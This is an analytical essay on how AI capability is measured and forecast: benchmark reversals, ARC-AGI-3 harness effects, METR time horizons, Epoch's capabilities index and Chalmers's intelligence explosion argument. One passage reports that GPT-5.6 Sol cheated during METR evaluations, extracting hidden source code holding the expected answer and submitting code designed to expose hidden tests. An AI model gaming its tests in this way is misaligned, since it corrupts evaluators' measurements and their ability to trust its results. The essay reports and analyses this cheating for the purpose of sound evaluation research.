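| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | 65.0 | 63.6 | – | – |
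| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 83.0 | – |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 57.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 37.3 | 19.1 |

Astra comes close to dominating Fable 5.1, leading on 14 of the 15 individual tests of ability for which OpenAI lists both. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects. But Fable 5.1 leads by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on whether we count the tests in OpenAI's list or use the index. OpenAI chose which tests to list, and some are its own internal tests.

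Lower down, the order changes more. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash almost ties with Astra on DeepSWE but gets only a third of Astra's score on Terminal-Bench, although both tests are about computing. Among the other four models, Gemini is the best on DeepSWE and the worst on Terminal-Bench, while Fable 5.1 goes from worst to best. Some of the gaps on DeepSWE are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap between Gemini and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench is almost 37 points.

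Astra beats its predecessor, Sol, on every test of ability for which OpenAI gives both scores. This is strict dominance, but whether it holds depends on which tests are included, because one lower score is enough to break it. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the index, runs its own version of a benchmark of economically valuable work, and Astra scored about 45 points below Sol there on Elo, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo formula, Sol's work would win a head-to-head comparison about 56% of the time. The drop is modest, and Astra improved on several of the company's other tests.

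These reversals are better evidence of jaggedness than how high or low each score is. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but AutomationBench may simply be harder. We can't call one model's scores uneven without a comparison, such as another model or a group of people. A reversal remains when either test is rescaled, as long as the order of the scores on each test stays the same.

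AI models can differ from people much more than they differ from each other. Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, which few members of the public could come close to. It scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve completely. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, although Sol did slightly better than Opus 5 on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2.

### One model with two scores

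ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions. They have to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan their moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and stores what the model will need later.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's score rose to 99.9% and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to about $19,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with this harness.

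Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement. It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Both of Astra's scores measure the model and its software together, and the higher one may be the relevant one for the takeover argument, since anyone using a powerful system would want to give it the best available software.

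Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. It regards the result as a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

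More reasoning did not always help. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% with low effort and 62.7% with the maximum. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects other cases where more computation lowers accuracy, and cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones or performance collapses as problems get more complex.

Researchers know little about what causes such gaps, partly because they rarely know which intermediate steps a large model computes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a small network on a task where the steps are known. The network is given a board of records and has to predict the category of the next board. Doing this properly requires one of five sums from the current board and a setting carried over from earlier boards. As the network learned to make the predictions, its ability to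 compute the sums developed unevenly, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. A large model might have similar gaps in skills that nobody tests directly, but the experiment can't show that it does.

### Profiles instead of totals

A single number summarizing an AI system's other test results predicts its score on an ordinary benchmark nearly as well as a profile does. Zhu tested this by hiding each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven tests. Release date and other information about scale explained 46% of the variance, a single average of the other tests explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The small advantage of three factors disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall.

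A single number is much less useful when we compare models with people, or when one missing ability could make a plan fail. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), therefore starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. It defines an AGI as a system with at least the range and level of mental skills of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems in ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and the ability to store new long-term memories, each worth a tenth of the total.

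The scores in individual areas are more informative than the total. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in long-term memory would get 90%, and so would a system that scored 90% in all ten, but the two would fail at very different jobs. The choice of areas also carries over a limitation from psychology. A model built on differences among people barely captures an ability that almost every adult has to the same degree, and a machine might lack that ability.

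Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) start from the tasks instead, rating how much each question demands of each of several abilities on scales that describe each level. A model's score for an ability is roughly the level at which its success rate falls to half. For example, a model that nearly always succeeds at level 2 of a reasoning scale, half the time at level 4 and almost never at level 5 would score 4. Adding new models to the sample would not change this score, whereas it could change every model's position on a general factor. In principle, people can answer the same questions and get scores on the same scales. But unless the levels are equal steps, we could not tell whether a model's two-level lead over a person in reasoning was larger than its one-level deficit in planning.

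## What do forecasts of capability growth measure?

Forecasters often plot AI capability against time and extend the line to predict when it will reach some level. The prediction's meaning depends on what the vertical axis measures, and an axis labeled "intelligence" can measure very different things.

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Raising a budget from $10 million to $100 million would therefore add as much intelligence as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner's chart compares AI models with schoolchildren, but its vertical axis is effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and the school grades are labels beside it. Both measures are based mainly on what goes into a model. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities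 Index are based on what models can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

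Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half for any β. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The models in this example are invented.

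| | 50% horizon | β | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 hours | 1 | 2 hours |
| Model B | 8 hours | 0.5 | 30 minutes |
| Model C | 4 hours | 1 | 1 hour |

Model B ranks above model C at 50% reliability but below it at 80%, so even the order of two models can depend on how reliable we need them to be.

The method works only because the time a task takes people is a good guide to whether models can do it. In 2025 METR found that models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, and rarely succeeded at tasks that take more than about four hours. The horizon measures human working time, and the AI system usually spends much less time on the same task. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

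### The series so far

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Five of these models show the trend.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
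| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

On METR's new set of tasks, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. On the older set of 170 tasks, it had doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024, so changing the tasks made growth over the same years look faster. The new set has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

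In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

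Changing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change strictly improved its performance. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, and without them it fell more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. One model can therefore do at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, and still have the shorter 50% horizon. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar distortion for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

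Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A model that can do nearly all of them fails too rarely to show where its limit is. In June 2026, METR (2026) also had difficulty measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and on others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

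METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace since 2024. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

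Whether an AI system should get credit for finding the answer key depends partly on what we want to know. Someone who needs working software should give it none, but skill at getting around restrictions may be the most relevant ability for an argument about AI systems escaping human control.

On 20 November 2026, METR extended the measure to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models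 designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### What a human hour can measure

Time is measured on a ratio scale, so a time horizon can literally double. The system can then complete tasks that are twice as long, but we wouldn't conclude that it is twice as capable, just as we wouldn't conclude that a runner is twice as fit because she can now cover 40 kilometres instead of 20.

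The unit also depends on whose hours we count. METR's testers know about as much about each task as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would be quicker. If insiders were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would change, however, if insiders' advantage varied with the length of the task. Suppose tasks that take a newcomer 1, 10 and 100 hours take an insider 1, 4 and 16. An AI system whose horizon grew tenfold in newcomer hours would have grown only fourfold in insider hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using a small and biased sample of testers and setting contrived tasks. METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length.

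Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026), listing the measure's limitations, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen, and a horizon of only about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when making coffee in the real world. The well-known chart therefore covers only a few rows of a capability profile.

Human completion time can't measure the difficulty of tasks that no human can do. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Nobody had finished the task alone, so it has no human completion time. Adding up the hours of everyone who failed would not show how long any one of them would have needed. Time horizons can show AI systems catching up with people on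 longer and longer projects, but they can't measure abilities that people don't have.

A horizon could even become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. METR's list mentions a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon. People can often finish a long project by working on it for longer. A system that could do the same might have an infinite horizon because its success rate would never fall below half, however long the task.

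### How Epoch's index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does not use human times. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, and estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the available scores.

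This makes it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The formula then gives the hard benchmark a difficulty 2 units higher. If a new model scores 50% on the hard one, it is 2 units more capable than the old model, even if it was never tested on the easy one.

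The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 100 to every *C* and every *D* leaves the differences unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Multiplying every *C* and *D* by 10 and dividing every α by 10 doesn't change the predictions either. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after adopting a different convention. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 25% more capable than one that scores 120.

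The index is an interval scale, with equal steps, only if we accept the form of the equation. Write *c* for *e*^*C* and *d* for *e*^*D*, and the equation becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*c*)^α)

A model that uses *c* predicts exactly the same scores as one that uses *C*, so no set of benchmark scores could show which of the two is really "capability". But if *C* rises by the same amount every year, *c* multiplies by the same factor every year, so the same history is a straight line for *C* and an exponential curve for *c*.

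The second version is also METR's equation, with *c* in place of the horizon and *d* in place of the human time. METR reports a quantity like *c*, and Epoch AI reports one like its logarithm, which explains much of the contrast between METR's accelerating curve and Epoch AI's steady line. Unlike Epoch AI, which infers difficulty from models' scores, METR measures *d* independently by timing people.

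The two measures imply a similar pace. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both measures compare many of the same models and rely heavily on software tasks.

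### One history on two axes

METR's series can show which claims about progress depend on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. The numbers below give the steps between the five models in the earlier table, first in minutes, as on a linear axis, and then in doublings, as on a logarithmic one.

| Step | Days between releases | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
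| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 61 | 1.0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 93 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 106 | 0.6 |

The models are in the same order on both axes, and they passed any given level on the same dates. If the estimates are right, Opus 4.5 was the first of the five to pass five hours, in November 2025, and stretching the axis doesn't change that.

Comparisons between gaps depend on whether the horizon is measured in minutes or in doublings. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in minutes, but only a seventh as large in doublings. The unit can even determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. The horizon grew by about 25 minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5 and by about 30 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, but in doublings its growth slowed from 0.22 a month to 0.16. The confidence intervals are too wide to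 establish either the acceleration or the slowdown, but the two units could give opposite results even if the measurements were perfectly precise.

Treating minutes as amounts of capability also has an odd consequence. By METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later. If a doubled horizon meant doubled capability, those ten weeks would have brought more progress than all the previous history of computing. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is an unremarkable 1.3 doublings.

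We can still compare how quickly two companies cover the same stretch of a scale. If one company's models take a year to go from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index and a rival's take six months, the rival was faster over that stretch on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. But a company improving its own best model never covers the same stretch twice, so we can't use this method to show that its progress has accelerated.

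Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. The estimate is based on Anthropic's internal capability index, which Naam says rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This comparison assumes that a point near the top of the index represents the same gain in capability as a point lower down.

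The result also depends on how one draws the line. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points well, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Forecasts depend more on these choices than records of the past do, because a forecaster has to assume a scale on which progress will stay steady. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of work, in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in mid-2028 if it doubles every 196 days, and some time in the 2050s if it keeps growing by 30 minutes a month. The last date is not a serious alternative, because METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data up to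 March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes. But a good fit to the past doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

### Benchmarks and real work

A long horizon on METR's tasks may also overstate what models do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

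Which group of tasks improved more depends on the measure. Success grew by a larger factor on the longer tasks, about 2.7 compared with 2, but failures fell more on the shorter tasks, by 30% compared with 25%.

Naam uses such data to estimate the models' 80% horizon on real tasks. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that the horizons predicted from capability indexes were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable with reports of week-long tasks, which appear to refer to 50% success. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that its 50% horizon on real tasks is roughly two hours. Naam compares 80% horizons in both cases, but the benchmark figure is itself projected from a capability index.

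If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the forecast dates would only move back by about a year and a half, or five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecasts. But five months is a short record, and the result depends on people's estimates of how long each task would have taken.

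### Forecasts and what happened

Several forecasts of measured performance have turned out too low. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose writer now works at METR, published predictions for the whole year. About a month later the writer already considered those about software engineering much too conservative. In another forecast, the median prediction was that models answering without written reasoning could pass a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, though few of the test's problems were still too hard for it.

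In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. November's doubling time of 3.6 months also works out to about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

Progress has fallen behind a more aggressive forecast. According to Naam, the AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025 by the leaders of the AI Futures Project, projected that by late 2026 AI systems would do software tasks that take people months. METR's latest measurement is about a week. A scenario isn't a median prediction, but the shortfall matters because the scenario's later events depend on the capabilities arriving on time.

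Many forecasters avoid these scales by predicting the date of an event. Such a forecast needs only a clear threshold, so changing the axis does not affect it. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set a higher bar for AGI, requiring a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, in 2047. The gap between 2028 and 2050 is due partly to disagreement about AI and partly to differences between the systems being forecast.

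The AI Futures Project's model combines the two approaches by extrapolating time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. The predicted date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. According to METR's list of limitations, changing this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

A forecast based on doublings depends on whether the doubling time changes. If the next doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months at a constant pace, about 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and about 64 months if each takes 10% more. If the times kept shrinking by 10%, even infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, since 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. The past series is too short and noisy to show which case we are in. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the intelligence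 explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all. That prediction depends on AI systems speeding up their own development, and a trend line for past models can't show that they will.

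## Does an intelligence explosion need a single scale?

Forecasters who expect AI progress to speed up usually rely on Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. David Chalmers worked out this argument in detail, first with a scale of intelligence and then without one. The second version avoids much of the dispute about what intelligence is, but it still depends on how we measure whatever is growing.

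### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
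3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no *defeaters*, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war or a decision not to build such systems could do this.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that we will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise requires a method of creating intelligence that people can easily improve. A learning algorithm is probably such a method. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent.

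The third premise is Good's loop, which Chalmers bases on his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

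The thesis could fail if each gain is smaller than the last. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain followed by gains of 5% and 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. A much slower decline in the gains also matters over many generations, as the table shows for a first gain of 10%.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | Highest level, as a multiple of the start | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
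|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 49 |
| 99% | about 17,000 | 65 |
| 98% | about 130 | 144 |
| 95% | about 7 | never |
| 50% | about 1.21 | never |

A hundredfold rise is therefore possible if each gain is 98% as large as the one before, but not if it is 95% as large. Nobody can estimate the returns to designing minds precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious problem for the proportionality thesis, but still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to make a large difference to what gets designed. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. He adds that speed could make up for some of the loss. If every machine were twice as fast as its creator and the first step took two years, the next steps would take one year, six months,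 three months and so on, and the whole series would fit into four years. Physical limits would prevent this, because the 49th machine would have to run more than 500 trillion times as fast as the people who started the series.

### The same series on three measures

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument depends on how we measure intelligence. He writes that if it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaling of that measure. The table shows a series that grows by 10% a generation on a measure *G*, along with two rescalings of *G*.

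| Generation | *G* | 1 + log₁₀ *G* | 2 − 1/*G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| 50 | 117 | 3.07 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 5.14 | 1.9999 |

All three measures rank the machines in the same order. On the first measure, intelligence explodes. On the second, it rises by the same small amount every generation and takes 2,392 generations to increase a hundredfold. On the third, it levels off and never reaches twice the starting level.

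Chalmers replies that we should consider only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. He also suggests defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. This makes the arithmetic work, but it requires a ratio scale, and intuition does little to help us find one. Most people are sure that a person is more intelligent than a mouse, but few could say whether the ratio is ten or a million.

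Rescaling doesn't change which machine first reaches a given ability, so a defender of the argument can avoid the problem by predicting which abilities the machines will reach and when. Rescaling also can't make a series of machines overtake a system above the level where the series stalls. For example, if the series levels off 21% above its starting level, it won't overtake a possible system 30% above the start, whatever scale is used.

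### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers's second version of the argument replaces intelligence with two capacities. *G* is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. *H* is a capacity we care about for its own sake. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* the ability to solve scientific problems. Chalmers argues that if we can create systems with more *G* than we have, and *H* rises with *G*, both will explode unless something stops them.

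He makes this precise with a few definitions, in which *a* and *b* are any two systems of the relevant kind.

- *G* **measures** a capacity if *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*) exactly when *a* has more of the capacity than *b*.
- *G* **strictly tracks** *H* if, whenever *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), *H*(*a*)/*H*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).
- *G* **loosely tracks** *H* if for every level *y* there is a level *x* such that any system with *G*(*a*) > *x* has *H*(*a*) > *y*.
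- *G*′(*a*) is the highest value of *G* that *a* could give to a system it creates.

*G* is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more *G* than we have, and *G* strictly tracks *G*′ in the line of ever better systems that starts with us. Suppose we score 100 for programming and the best system we can create scores 110. That system scores 1.1 times as much as we do, so it must be able to create one that scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next system can create one that scores at least 133. The systems don't need to be good at anything except programming.

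*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) takes the same view. It calls the dispute over whether general intelligence exists a "red herring", because any self-amplifying capacity would be enough for the argument if it correlated with the abilities that matter.

Strict tracking still involves ratios, so rescaling causes the same problem. If we replace *G* with 1 + log₁₀ *G*, each generation adds about 0.041. Systems that score 1 and 2 can then create systems that score at most 1.041 and 2.041. The second system scores twice as much as the first, but its best creation scores only 1.96 times as much as the first system's best creation. Strict tracking fails, although the machines and their abilities have not changed. We therefore need a reason to measure programming ability in one unit and not another.

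Loose tracking is much easier to satisfy. If we treat *y* as a task that a system either can or can't do, such as finding a certain flaw in a program, loose tracking means only that a system with enough *G* can do it. The *G* required may be very large. In Chalmers's example, a hundredfold rise in *H* needs a thousandfold rise in *G*, which would take 73 generations at 10% each. If *H* rose only as 1 + log₁₀ *G*, a hundredfold rise would take the 2,392 generations in the earlier calculation. *G* would still loosely track *H*, even though nobody should expect to see a hundredfold rise in *H*.

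*G* might explode while the abilities we care about don't, a possibility Chalmers calls a *correlation obstacle*. He considers it an open question how closely abilities are correlated, and he warns that correlations found in people might not hold in machines. So part of the dispute about general intelligence still matters here. Whether or not intelligence is one thing, we need to know which abilities increase along with *G*.

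He also offers two ways to weaken the requirement. The correlation needs to hold only for some type of system that designers could keep building. And *G* need not correlate with *H* itself, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems with *H*. For example, the engineers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten the best Go players themselves, but their program could.

### Objections to the loop

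In a 2011 parody, Robin Hanson imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness". She uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, until she can take over the world. Hanson thinks this is silly because no such theory exists. He argues that "intelligence" in intelligence explosion scenarios mostly means mental betterness, a name for many useful abilities, and that there is generally no quick way to improve many different abilities at once. One exception is removing an artificial handicap. For example, a drugged person can get better at everything when the drug wears off.

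This is a good objection to a loop that improves everything directly. It is weaker against the version with *G*, because a machine that improves only at programming could start that loop. Hanson could still object that the other abilities would not follow, which is the correlation obstacle. But the scores of AI systems on many different tests have risen together, so the evidence from AI is less favourable to him than the parody suggests.

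In a comment reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, Hanson argues that humanity's total capacity has long grown at an increasing rate. He thinks it matters whether our descendants have more capacity than we do and different values, but makes little difference whether their advantage comes from intelligence or raw physical power. He separately objected to Chalmers that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, and that this and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered, in a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, that three points a decade is only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap he had in mind.

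Econlib (2013) published the simpler objection that smarter creatures in the real world show no clear tendency to make themselves smarter. This is true of people, but people have never been able to edit their brains as programmers edit software. Good's loop also doesn't require a machine to improve itself, because the machine can build a separate successor.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a better analogy. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, which should lead to a teaching explosion. Chalmers thinks this fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains limit what anyone can learn. AI designers might avoid the brain's limit by building a larger system. The first objection is that the proportionality thesis may not hold for teaching, and the analogy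 shows that the thesis can easily be false for a skill that is used to teach itself.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to Chalmers in *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. This reply is reasonable if the measure is meant to identify important results, but it doesn't help with the proportionality thesis, because a measure built around human concerns may be a poor guide to how good a machine is at designing machines.

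Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, came close when he pointed out that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument had defined each gain as at least a fixed size. This is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep making gains of that size.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

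In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that intelligence would then grow extremely fast for a long time.

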